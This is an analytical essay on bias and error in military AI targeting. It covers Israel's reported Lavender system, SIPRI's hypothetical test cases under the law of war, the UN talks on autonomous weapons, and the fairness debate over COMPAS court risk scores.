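According to the officers, Lavender gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million people a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known operatives and then looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. The Post's sources said these included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing address or phone number frequently, and being mentioned in Hamas files.

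These traits are proxies, like the prepaid phone cards in Bruun and Bo's hypothetical example, and war makes them less reliable. People who flee bombing change address. One officer told +972 Magazine that Palestinians change phones constantly in wartime, and lose them or give them to a friend or a wife. The army's attacks could therefore make ordinary residents look more like militants.

A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. A system trained on such examples treats the way these workers communicate as a sign of a fighter, so it becomes more likely to flag other civilians who communicate similarly. Officers said that Lavender wrongly flagged police, militants' relatives, and residents who shared an operative's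 name and nickname.

Bode and Bhila warn that the labels behind kill lists can reflect cruder stereotypes, such as an assumption that any devout Muslim is "extreme". The officers complained about who counted as a member of Hamas, which people had to decide before Lavender was trained, and did not allege stereotypes of that kind.

Someone has to choose the score above which a person becomes a target, and a higher threshold produces a shorter list. The head of the data-science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, said in a 2023 lecture, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that commanders constantly demanded more targets, and that on days when there were none the army attacked at a lower threshold. The list reached about 37,000 people at its peak. B. also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly,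 the machine began to flag civil defence workers and police officers.

### Ten percent of 37,000

The officers said Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets and found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then approved its lists wholesale, and officers were not required to ask why Lavender had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence.

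An error rate of 10 percent among 37,000 people means about 3,700 were wrongly marked. Nobody has published how many of them the army attacked. The figure is also uncertain, because if the sample contained 300 people, chance alone would allow a true figure anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. The error rate applied to the list on the day of the check, and lowering the threshold would normally raise the rate, because the people added resemble known militants less. The reviewers may also have used the same loose definition as the trainers, and so could have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

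The same 3,700 people make up about one in 620 people in Gaza, but that figure is as falsely reassuring as the Patriot error rate per sortie.

### Twenty seconds each

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human". He used the time to check that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice. According to the officers, this and an estimate of civilian casualties were the only human checks the army required before it bombed the home of a suspected junior militant.

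The Post gives a wider range. Its sources said that analysts vetted recommendations from the Gospel and Lavender for anything from three minutes to five hours, and that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock early in the war. Together the two accounts allow a rough calculation of what slower review of the whole list would have cost:

| Time per person | Reviewer-hours for 37,000 people | Hours for each of 300 reviewers |
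|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 0.7 |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 62 |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 617 |

Checking each person for 30 minutes instead of 20 seconds would have taken 90 times as long, but 300 people working ten hours a day could still have finished the list in about a week. They would have spent five hours for each person they removed from the list if they had caught every mistake, or ten hours if they had caught only half. The soldiers had other work, and an army that attacks people as soon as they come home cannot always wait a week. Still, these figures weaken one officer's argument to +972 that junior militants were not worth the manpower and that war leaves no time to "incriminate every target".

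Extra time would help only if reviewers looked at the right evidence. The check for sex rested on the army's belief that the military wings have no women, so a woman's voice meant the machine had probably made a mistake. The check could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of this second kind.

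### The army's denial and the Post's account

The Israeli military rejects this description. It told +972 that no such kill list exists and that it does not use AI to incriminate targets. It said its systems are "auxiliary tools" and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful under army directives and international law. It also said it weighs the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each attack, and does not attack when the harm would be excessive. According to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it called some of the claims "baseless" and attributed others to a flawed understanding of its rules. It told The Guardian that the system is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate.

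Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which the Unit 8200 commander described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. But like the army, he insisted that people make the final decisions. The main dispute is therefore whether analysts in the first weeks of the war actually carried out the examination that the directives required.

On that question the Post's account is closer to +972's than to the army's. The Post's sources said that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the start of the war. In some cases poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration, and at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male. One source thought that halving the work was acceptable in wartime: "The problem was that then they sometimes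 cut all the work." But the process could take five hours, which is inconsistent with every approval taking 20 seconds. Practice probably varied between units and from week to week, and the 20-second figure may describe only the fastest approvals. Both investigations rely on anonymous sources, so some people may have spoken to both.

The Post also found that reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, although analysts could open a recommendation and see the information behind it. An internal audit found that some Arabic-processing software misinterpreted key slang. Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists, so it had fewer people who could notice such errors.

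### Commanders' rules

Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argues that failures of accuracy or discrimination in targeting "must be blamed solely on human choices". He made this argument in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published about nine months into the war. Much of the +972 testimony supports him. In earlier wars, senior commanders were the only people the army would target at home. After 7 October, the officers said, it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank. It preferred to attack them at home, where they were easier to locate, and a tracking program called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when targets arrived there. To save expensive bombs, the army used unguided ones on junior members.

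The army also fixed in advance how many civilians an attack could kill. Two officers said the limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20 in the first weeks, although B. said it fell to five for a time and then rose again. +972's sources said the army had previously accepted no civilian deaths in attacks on low-ranking militants. The American general Peter Gersten said that in the campaign against Islamic State, the usual limit for an attack on a low-level commander was zero.

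These rules probably affected the death toll more than Lavender's errors did. One officer described a typical case in which a house holds one Hamas operative and ten civilians. A hundred attacks on such houses, with 10 percent of the targets misidentified, would kill 1,100 people, 1,010 of them civilians. Perfect identification would prevent ten of the attacks and save 110 lives, but the other 90 attacks would still kill 900 civilians and 90 militants.

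Even so, "solely" goes too far as an account of causes. A policy of attacking every junior member needs a list of junior members, and B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an opinion essay in +972, makes the point with a cabinet exchange reported by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. Two days into the war, the chief of staff told Prime Minister Netanyahu that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and the answer was that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000. Ben Daniel concludes that AI gave political leaders the means to act on their intent.

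The software also let fairly junior people make highly consequential decisions. One source told +972 that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped. He later came to see this as a serious decision that nobody at a high level had made.

### Testimony from 2025 and 2026

More soldiers have since spoken, though many of them to the same journalist. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe their documentary of the same name, for which they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. The title is the army's shorthand for collateral damage. Balmer (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, that officers in the film describe an AI-assisted system that drew on thousands of hacked phones, and say that the words "daddy's home" on a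 child's phone were enough to trigger an attack. The film-makers had already published some of the testimony in news reports, so the 24 interviews do not count as new confirmation of what the first six soldiers said. Sophia Goodfriend offers somewhat more independent support in the London Review of Books, writing that her own sources confirmed wide use of Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy?

The army's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, called the film an attack on the State of Israel and promised to examine legal action. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* noted in September 2026 that army officials had not yet seen it. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, offers a more substantial defence. He argues that the film presents a partial view of the targeting chain as the whole, because intelligence and casualty estimates were inputs to decisions, not the decisions themselves.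 This defence would be strong if decision-makers often rejected those inputs. Records of scores, review times and refusals could show whether they did, but Israel has not released any. Sylvia thinks outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

Casualty figures also cannot establish how the army chose its targets. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, but it does not separate fighters from civilians. UN figures cited by +972 show that more than half of those killed in the first month, 6,120 people, belonged to 1,340 families. That fits a policy of bombing homes, however the army selected them.

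### Systematic killing and the case for slower review

The ethicists Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that systems that process human beings as data make it easier to devalue the victims and weaken the moral restraint of those who do the killing. The article is about autonomous weapons and appeared before the Lavender story. Some defenders of military AI expect it to reduce atrocities because machines feel neither rage nor fear. Renic and Schwarz dispute this, pointing out that people have carried out much of history's mass killing coldly, by procedure.

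Both defenders and critics of Lavender could cite B.'s testimony. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is the defenders' argument. But he added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." He and other officers also described a vengeful mood in the army after 7 October. If their account is right, anger shaped the rules that the army then applied through a dispassionate procedure, and it is hard to know how much restraint the same officers would have shown without the software.

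Oversight is supposed to correct a system's bias, but the check for sex added a bias of its own. Reviewers treated being male as confirmation, so a wrongly listed woman had a good chance of coming off the list and a wrongly listed man had none. This repeats the pattern of Shoker's military-age male, except that even age was not a firm condition, since one source said that Lavender marked some minors. If the armed wings really have no women, sex can rule women out as fighters, but it cannot distinguish a fighter from the other men and boys of Gaza. Even if half of the 3,700 wrongly marked people had been women, a perfect check for sex would have left about 1,850 men on the list. The check also did not protect women in general, who died in large numbers as members of the targets' households.

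Sylvia replies that better use of the same technology could save civilians. He would set a high threshold and require corroboration from another kind of source, such as phone signals or a human informant. Analysts and commanders would have to understand why the model had flagged someone. Planning software could also show them the likely civilian harm from different bombs and timings before they chose. After each attack, staff would check who had died and feed the errors back into the model. According to +972's sources, the army had abolished damage assessments for attacks on junior militants, so Lavender's mistakes were unlikely to be discovered.

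Ben Daniel doubts that accuracy leads to restraint. He writes that as Israeli bombs became more precise, the number of unintended victims grew, because precision became an argument for using more force. His objection does not refute Sylvia's proposals, which would make the process slower as well as more accurate. But a high threshold and a half-hour review would have left commanders with few or no targets on some days, and B. says that they lowered the threshold on such days.

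## Biased target recognition under the law of war: SIPRI's test cases

Outsiders cannot assess in much detail whether Lavender complies with the law of war, because Israel has released neither the system's training data nor records of how officers used it. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, used invented cases instead. In February 2025 it invited 15 experts from governments, industry, universities, civil society and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) to a two-day workshop on how a biased system could lead to an unlawful attack. SIPRI published the results that August in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, the research behind Bruun and Bo's article on phone cards and wheelchairs.

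Nobody tested a real system, so the cases show how a breach could happen but not how often one would. The participants spoke on condition that they would not be quoted by name. The report gives no vote counts, so "most of the consulted experts" could mean eight people or fourteen.

SIPRI distinguishes two kinds of error. In misidentification, a system mistakes a protected person or object for a target, as with the phone cards. In failure to identify, it does not register a protected person at all, as with the wheelchairs. SIPRI leaves aside systems that overlook real fighters, such as a weapon trained only on images of men that misses a female fighter, because that error poses no humanitarian risk.

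### A munition that knows one sign of surrender

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area, looks for a target and dives into it. One of the workshop's test cases is a loitering munition that targets people. Its designers have trained it not to attack when it detects arms raised above the head, a proxy for intent to surrender.

The error starts with a shortage of examples, because fighters seldom surrender and few images of it exist. If surrender appears in one of every 1,000 training examples, a model that never recognises it is still right 99.9 percent of the time. Gestures of surrender also vary between cultures, and a wounded man may be unable to lift both arms. The munition classifies such a person as still fighting and kills him, although the law forbids attacks on anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender.

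The participants broadly agreed that an autonomous weapon could not lawfully attack people if its designers had not prepared it for local ways of surrendering. They left open whether any autonomous weapon should attack people. Training the weapon on more gestures would help it recognize surrender, but it would then also spare more fighters who had only lifted their arms to climb a wall. An army that wants an effective weapon therefore has a reason to limit the gestures it is trained on.

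### Weapons stores and command posts

Two other munitions search for buildings, one for weapons stores, which are military by nature, and the other for temporary command posts, which are military only by use. A farmhouse, for example, becomes a lawful target when commanders move in and normally stops being one when they leave.

Both munitions identify buildings by their shape, layout, architectural style and materials. If the developers learned these features in one region, the munition may mistake another region's thick-walled grain store for an arsenal. It would then destroy a civilian building and perhaps kill the people inside, which the rule of distinction is supposed to prevent.

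The participants considered the search for command posts more dangerous. A farmhouse with officers in it looks much like any other, so the system has to identify command posts by the people coming and going, and it may mistake worshippers at a local religious gathering for enemy command staff. Some experts concluded more generally that a system becomes more vulnerable to bias the more it relies on human behaviour.

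Whether such an attack is unlawful depends partly on how specific a target profile must be. Some experts held that the law requires judging each person or object individually and in context, which a general profile cannot do. Others thought the law gives armies broad discretion. SIPRI takes the middle position that an army exceeds its discretion if it uses an unreasonable criterion that produces systematic errors the army could have foreseen.

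### A civilian count that leaves people out

The workshop's battle-management program is a decision-support system that estimates how many civilians are near a target and recommends a weapon based on its radius, angle and payload.

Suppose a program infers the presence of civilians from phone activity. A poor neighbourhood with few phones then looks emptier than it is, and the program recommends a larger bomb. The commander weighs the expected harm in good faith, but relies on a count that is too low and kills people he did not know were there. If the true number would have made the harm excessive, the attack may breach the rule of proportionality.

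War makes such counts less accurate because the population changes after developers have collected their data. SIPRI cites a figure from the *International Review of the Red Cross* that people with disabilities make up around 16 percent of a population in peacetime and up to 30 percent during conflict. If a program detected everyone else but overlooked half of the people with disabilities, it would miss about 80 of 1,000 residents in peacetime, and the same program would miss up to 150 during conflict.

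Many disabilities do not affect how a person looks to a camera, so the real undercount would probably be smaller. But a model that has learned that residents leave after a warning may also classify a house as empty when someone who cannot walk far is still inside.

People with disabilities also face the opposite error. A threat-detection system trained on few examples of people with sensory, intellectual or psychosocial impairments may classify their shouting or failure to respond as hostile.

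Gender bias can also put both women and men at risk. In *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, a feminist study for UNIDIR, Chandler (2021) warns that developers tend to treat men as the standard human being. Software that estimates a weapon's physical effects from male bodies alone could misjudge the danger to children or pregnant women. Chandler also warns that algorithms may be less likely to recognise civilian men as civilians, much as military-age males were assumed to be combatants in the drone wars.

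### Carelessness as a breach

A breach of distinction or proportionality is harder to establish in these cases because nobody intends to harm a civilian. Lawyers judge proportionality by what a commander could reasonably have expected at the time, regardless of who was actually in the building. An officer who relied in good faith on a wrong civilian count may therefore have complied with the law.

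The rule of precautions closes much of this gap, because an army can break it through negligence alone. In SIPRI's view, users breach this rule if they act on a flawed recommendation without considering possible bias or checking further. The duty arguably extends to the design of the software. An army that trained a system only on data from Western media, for instance, might fail to meet it.

Lawyers still dispute what this standard of care demands. Even when a state has been negligent, an individual officer may not be guilty of a war crime, because a conviction for attacking civilians normally requires proof of intent or something close to it.

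Much therefore depends on whether the army should have foreseen the bias. If an army stays ignorant by skipping an easy test of its software on different groups, it is hard to argue that it took constant care, and each published warning makes ignorance a weaker excuse. Lavender is a simpler case than those at the workshop, because the officers said that the army approved the lists wholesale after its own check had found one target in ten to be wrong. An army would be harder to blame for missing a custom that no outsider had recorded.

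### Does the ban on discrimination cover targeting?

A program could undercount the same minority in every attack without making any single attack disproportionate. If a target is important enough, killing twelve civilians may be as lawful as killing the ten the program predicted, even if the two it missed always come from that minority. If the ban on adverse distinction applies, it would address this pattern.

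The ban clearly protects people in an army's power, such as prisoners. SIPRI concludes from human rights law that the ban covers both direct discrimination, such as withholding food from prisoners because of their sexual orientation, and indirect discrimination, such as serving everyone the same meal when some prisoners' religion forbids it. Biased software would often discriminate indirectly, because it applies one procedure to everybody.

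The main argument against extending the ban to targeting is that Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the modern targeting rules, does not mention adverse distinction in its part on the conduct of warfare. However, the ICRC's study of customary law describes the ban as covering the application of humanitarian law in general, which includes the targeting rules. French and Canadian military manuals also recognise the ban, and some states have explicitly said that it applies to targeting.

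The answer would matter for the check for sex that Israeli officers described. By the criteria SIPRI takes from human rights law, a distinction is arbitrary if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It treats people unfavourably.
- Others in a relevantly similar situation fare better.
- It rests on a characteristic such as gender, race or age.
- It has no objective and reasonable justification.

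Civilian men on Lavender's list fared worse than civilian women on it because they were men, which meets the first three conditions. To contest the fourth, the army would have to cite its belief that the armed groups have no women, but that belief justifies only removing women from the list.

SIPRI argues that the duty of constant care requires states to prevent discriminatory effects in any case, which would make the dispute less important in practice. But constant care is a duty to reduce harm to civilians, and it does not obviously require an army to spread the remaining harm evenly.

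### Better data and more surveillance

Where gaps in the data cause errors, SIPRI recommends adding data from the place where the army will use the system, covering its religious minorities, family structures and dialects. Legal reviews of new weapons could compare results across groups, and gender and cultural advisers could help choose proxies. Some officials told SIPRI that they would never buy a system whose training data they could not see.

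Testing a system separately on each group can reveal errors that an average hides. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender, and the worst misclassified about a third of dark-skinned women. In *Falling under the radar*, Bode (2024) is more pessimistic about what such research shows, because systems like these had seemed to work when their makers tested them. She argues that technical repairs will not be enough unless discriminatory attitudes also change, including those in the engineering professions. Attitudes do influence what developers decide to test, but a test that a regulator requires can find an error whatever the developers believe.

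Private companies build many military systems on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other developers adapt. This creates a practical difficulty because the people who train such a model may not know which war it will be used in.

To collect local data on how members of a minority dress, gather and travel, an army or its contractor also has to watch them, and keep watching as the war changes their lives. Experts at the workshop called surveillance the flipside of contextual data. The residents have not agreed to it, and the same records can help an army find and attack them. Records of normal phone use in a neighbourhood, for example, could help one system recognise civilians and help another rank them as suspects, as Lavender did.

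The dilemma is mildest for buildings, which an army can photograph without recording much about anyone's private life. It is probably worst for disability, because detecting it better may require records of people's health or unusual behaviour. Developers could avoid some of the intrusion by using synthetic examples, but these would reflect only what the developers already knew.

### Keeping autonomous weapons away from people

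Most of the experts SIPRI consulted preferred to avoid the problem by limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature and by keeping the weapons out of populated areas. A weapon designed to detect only tanks or radar stations needs no data on how civilians live, so this approach also removes most of the surveillance dilemma.

Israel objected to this kind of limit at UN talks in March 2024, saying it saw no basis in humanitarian law for treating some lawful military objectives differently when the weapon is autonomous (quoted in Acheson, 2024, *Red Flags of Automating Violence*). This is correct about which targets are lawful, since a command post in a farmhouse is as lawful a target as a tank. But the experts' limit concerns which targets a machine can reliably recognise, and the duty to verify targets already makes that a legal question. Even this limit would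 not prevent every error, as the grain store shows.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, citing algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity. These two reasons would not always support the same policy. If a future munition recognised surrender as well as a careful soldier does, the argument from bias would be much weaker, but the argument from dignity would still apply because the objection is to a machine choosing whom to kill, however accurately. Chandler bases her proposal more directly on harm, calling for moratoriums or bans on military AI that could continue or worsen gender-based harms.

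If a ban on targeting people or a limit to military objects applied only to autonomous weapons, it would not cover decision-support systems. For these systems, SIPRI relies on human verification but leaves open whether users in a fast operation can also be expected to look for bias, though an officer with 20 seconds per target plainly could not.

### A system less biased than soldiers

Bruun and Bo acknowledge that armed forces made disastrous decisions from unconscious assumptions long before they had AI. One could therefore require only that a system be less biased than the soldiers it assists or replaces. The best argument for this standard is that the law requires feasible care, not perfection, and that rejecting an imperfect machine would lead to more civilian deaths if the machine killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. Developers can also test a system on a million images and correct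 it, which they cannot do with soldiers.

But a system can make fewer mistakes than soldiers and still be more biased. Suppose an army screens 1,000 civilians, 100 of whom belong to a minority. Soldiers mistake 5 percent of each group for fighters, while a machine mistakes 1 percent of the majority and 9 percent of the minority:

| Civilians mistaken for fighters | Majority (900) | Minority (100) | Total |
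|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Machine | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The machine makes 32 fewer mistakes than the soldiers, but nearly twice as many against the minority. Someone who cares only about the total should choose the machine, whereas a rule against greater bias would forbid it. But if the machine's speed allowed the army to screen ten times as many people, it would make 180 mistakes, more than three times the soldiers' total.

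Bode objects to the idea that AI could be "better than human judgement", because people's judgments shape a system throughout its life. That is true, but such a system could still make fewer errors than a tired soldier. To find out, researchers would have to test soldiers and software on the same cases and compare the errors for each group, but SIPRI cites no such test.

### Whether fairer targeting is the right aim

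Ray Acheson, who directs the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, spoke at a UN event that SIPRI co-hosted in October 2025. In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, Acheson (2025) warns that a machine's bias might be deliberate, since someone could program a weapon to attack people with certain markers or identities.

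SIPRI's definition covers only unintended bias, so it excludes this weapon. One could defend this omission because the law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, with or without software. But an army can also deliberately choose a crude sign of membership, such as being male, and then describe the resulting deaths as errors. Acheson calls treating all men in Gaza as militants an act of gender-based violence, a description that applies whether or not the software worked as intended.

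Acheson wants states to stop integrating AI into military systems, and says there is no evidence so far of its benefits. Little public evidence contradicts this for software that selects people to attack. The argument is weaker for missile defence, where Patriot's older automation protected people in 2003.

Postcolonial critics focus on who builds the weapons and who writes the rules. A small number of powerful states develop most of these systems and may use them in countries whose languages and customs the developers know poorly. Error rates from tests at home would then be a poor guide to performance abroad. The people most at risk also have little voice in the negotiations. When the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons met in May 2023, Algeria and South Africa were the only African states to speak, and both spoke briefly. This critique supports stronger rules on bias and broader participation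 in writing them, but it does not by itself require a ban.

### Bias in the UN talks

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. At the group's 2023 meeting, the Philippines asked for a clearer reference to racial and gender bias, and Mexico wanted measures to prevent bias, not just mitigate it. In its report, the group encouraged states only to reduce "unintended bias".

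The working paper *Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons* followed in March 2024. It warned about inequality, and also that bias could distort targeting assessments and so affect compliance with the law of war. Bode, writing that month, named six sponsors: Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama. SIPRI also lists Austria, Belgium and Uruguay, and UNIDIR later counted ten sponsors, so more states apparently joined after the paper's release. Germany also funded SIPRI's project.

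Bode describes the March 2024 debate as the group's most substantive on bias to that point. Ireland wanted any future framework to include positive obligations on bias. The United States was more reserved, and Acheson reports that its delegates tried to qualify the notions of bias and discrimination. SIPRI cites an American statement from the same session as an example of the neutral account of bias.

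The group then addressed bias in the draft it revised from session to session. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, states should take measures to prevent and mitigate unintended bias "as much as possible", including bias in data sets. A separate clause uses the same wording for automation bias. Neither clause mentions race, gender or disability.

Under the draft, states should also restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects", which is a version of the experts' limit. Read literally, this excludes attacks on people, but it would still permit the riskier search for command posts, because a building in military use can also be a military object.

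According to the draft, states should take the measures against bias "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, asked the group to delete those words so that the measures could become the basis for legal rules. A government could also cite the phrase to argue that such measures are voluntary, whereas Bruun and Bo think existing law may already require armies to address bias.

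The provisions on bias were still in the group's draft final report in September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, records Peru's support for keeping them. Armenia welcomed them in an earlier part of the debate, according to the United Nations transcript of that part. Chile regretted that the draft no longer gave explainability equal weight with reliability and traceability. That change matters for bias because users who cannot learn why a system selected a target will struggle to notice that it did so for a bad reason.

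In November the treaty's members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument but did not agree to negotiate binding rules (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The December 2025 draft covers only autonomous weapons, so even if states made it binding, it would not apply to Lavender or to the workshop's battle-management program.

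## Court risk scores and the EU AI Act: the civilian counterpart

Civilian authorities also use software to judge who is dangerous. The most disputed example is COMPAS, a product of the American company Northpointe that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The score is based on the defendant's criminal record and on factors such as work, education, drug use and friends' arrests. Judges in several American states see the scores when deciding on sentences or pretrial release. COMPAS is far easier for outsiders to check than Lavender, because court records show which defendants later faced new charges.

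### Two ways to be fair

The news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reported that a warning from COMPAS was about equally reliable for both races, but that the mistakes fell very differently:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
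|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, among those marked as higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Marked as higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Marked as low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |

A black defendant who did not reoffend was thus about twice as likely as a white one to be classed as higher risk. Northpointe replied that COMPAS was fair because defendants classed as higher risk reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. The criminologist Anthony Flores and his colleagues made the closely related argument that equal scores meant equal risk. ProPublica answered that the company was taking the perspective of its customers, mainly judges, and that the scores look different from the perspective of defendants wrongly classed as future criminals.

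Both sides used a reasonable measure. A judge wants to know how likely a defendant with a high score is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend is concerned with how likely the software is to flag him anyway.

### Why the two measures conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that a tool generally cannot satisfy both sides when one group reoffends more often than the other. Her argument rests on one formula:

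FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- **p** is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- **FNR**, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- **FPR**, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flags anyway.

The formula follows from counting correct and wrong flags. If a share p of the group reoffends, the tool correctly flags p × (1−FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the share wrongly flagged by 1−p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false-positive rate.

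If a tool has the same positive predictive value and the same false-negative rate for two groups with different base rates, its false-positive rate must be higher for the group with the higher base rate, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or catches nobody. Developers can equalise the false-positive rates, but only by making warnings less reliable for one group or by missing more of the other group's reoffenders.

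ProPublica's figures imply base rates of about 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white ones. Suppose COMPAS had been right about 61 percent of the people it flagged in each group and had missed 35 percent of the reoffenders in each. The false-positive rates would have been about 43 and 27 percent, so the difference in base rates alone could produce most of the reported gap in false-positive rates.

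That does not show that COMPAS is fair, because the base rates come from police and court records, which miss many crimes. If police arrest black men more often than other people who do the same things, the records will show more reoffending among black men even if they reoffend no more than others.

ProPublica's base rates are also too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the journalists built their data set, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake had little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But by Chouldechova's formula, correcting it lowers the share of flagged defendants who reoffended from about 60 percent to a little over half.

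### The formula applied to targeting

Chouldechova's formula holds for any tool that sorts people into two classes, including one that flags suspected fighters. Suppose an army uses such a tool to screen two districts of 100,000 people each. In both, the tool misses 20 percent of the fighters, and 90 percent of the people it flags are fighters, which is the accuracy that officers reported for Lavender.

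| | District with 1% fighters | District with 5% fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Civilians | 99,000 | 95,000 |
| Fighters flagged | 800 | 4,000 |
| Civilians wrongly flagged | 89 | 444 |
| Share of civilians wrongly flagged | 0.09% | 0.47% |

A civilian in the second district is about five times as likely to end up on the list as one in the first, only because more fighters live nearby. If the two districts are home to different ethnic groups, one group bears the extra risk. A commander who knows only the 90 percent figure would think the software equally good in both districts.

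To bring the second district's rate down to 0.09 percent, the army would have to make about 98 percent of its flags there correct. If it could not improve on 90 percent, it could flag only about 770 of the 5,000 fighters.

An accuracy figure from one place can also mislead an army in another. If the army uses the second district's software in the first district and the error rates stay the same, the software will flag 800 fighters and about 460 civilians, so only 63 percent of its flags will be correct. A test result of "90 percent accurate" therefore means little unless the testers also report how common fighters were among the people tested.

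### Deeks on borrowing from the courts

In *Predicting Enemies*, the American law professor Ashley Deeks (2018) expected the US military to adapt tools used by courts and police to help it decide whom to detain, where to patrol and whom to attack. In 2019, her *Detaining by algorithm* still described this as something armies might soon begin. Less than five years later, according to Israeli officers, their army was using the Lavender system to choose people to kill.

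Detention is the military task closest to court risk scoring. American forces held at least 150,000 people in Afghanistan and Iraq, and an officer reviewing a detainee's case, much like a judge deciding on bail, has to predict what the person will do if released. Targeting more closely resembles the Chicago police's Strategic Subject List, which ranked about 1,400 people by their chance of being involved in a shooting, as perpetrator or victim, based partly on the criminal records of people arrested alongside them.

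Analysts can look for other evidence that a man belongs to an armed group before they act, because membership is a fact about the present. In that respect an army's task is easier than a court's, since nobody can check in advance whether a defendant will reoffend.

But Deeks thought the army's data would be much worse than the courts'. One group of researchers trained a bail algorithm on data from more than 500,000 defendants arrested in New York City and tested it on another 200,000. An army that arrives in a foreign country has nothing comparable, and soldiers under fire have little reason to keep careful records. In Iraq, a team that used data to fight roadside bombs had its best information on the least effective ones, those that had failed to explode. Deeks also warned, as Bruun and Bo later did, against treating a weapon as a sign of danger in places where men commonly carry one, such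 as Afghanistan or Yemen.

She expected automation bias to be at least as strong in soldiers as in judges, because soldiers have less time, may have to do several complex tasks at once and are probably more comfortable with technology. Her point about time is sound. The West Point experiment seems to weaken the one about technology, because cadets followed wrong advice less often than young civilians did, though nobody has run the same test on judges.

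### Appeals and evidence of error

A Wisconsin judge gave Eric Loomis a long sentence partly because COMPAS, a risk assessment program, had rated him high risk. Its developer, Northpointe, treated the software as a trade secret, so Loomis could not examine how it had reached his score, and he argued that this violated his right to due process. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016, and in 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Still, Loomis knew that the score existed and could challenge its use in court.

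A wartime detainee has less protection. The Fourth Geneva Convention lets civilians appeal when a state interns them for security reasons, but Deeks notes that it does not expressly require the state to show them the evidence. In conflicts with armed groups, international law does not require any forum for challenging detention.

| | Criminal defendant | Security detainee | Person on a target list |
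|---|---|---|---|
| Knows of the accusation | Yes | Perhaps only in part | Normally not |
| Can contest it | In court and on appeal | At a review, if the state holds one | Not before the attack |
| Later sign of a mistake | No new charge after release | No return to fighting after release | Only what an investigation of the death finds |
| Possible correction | Release or a new sentence | Release | None for the dead |

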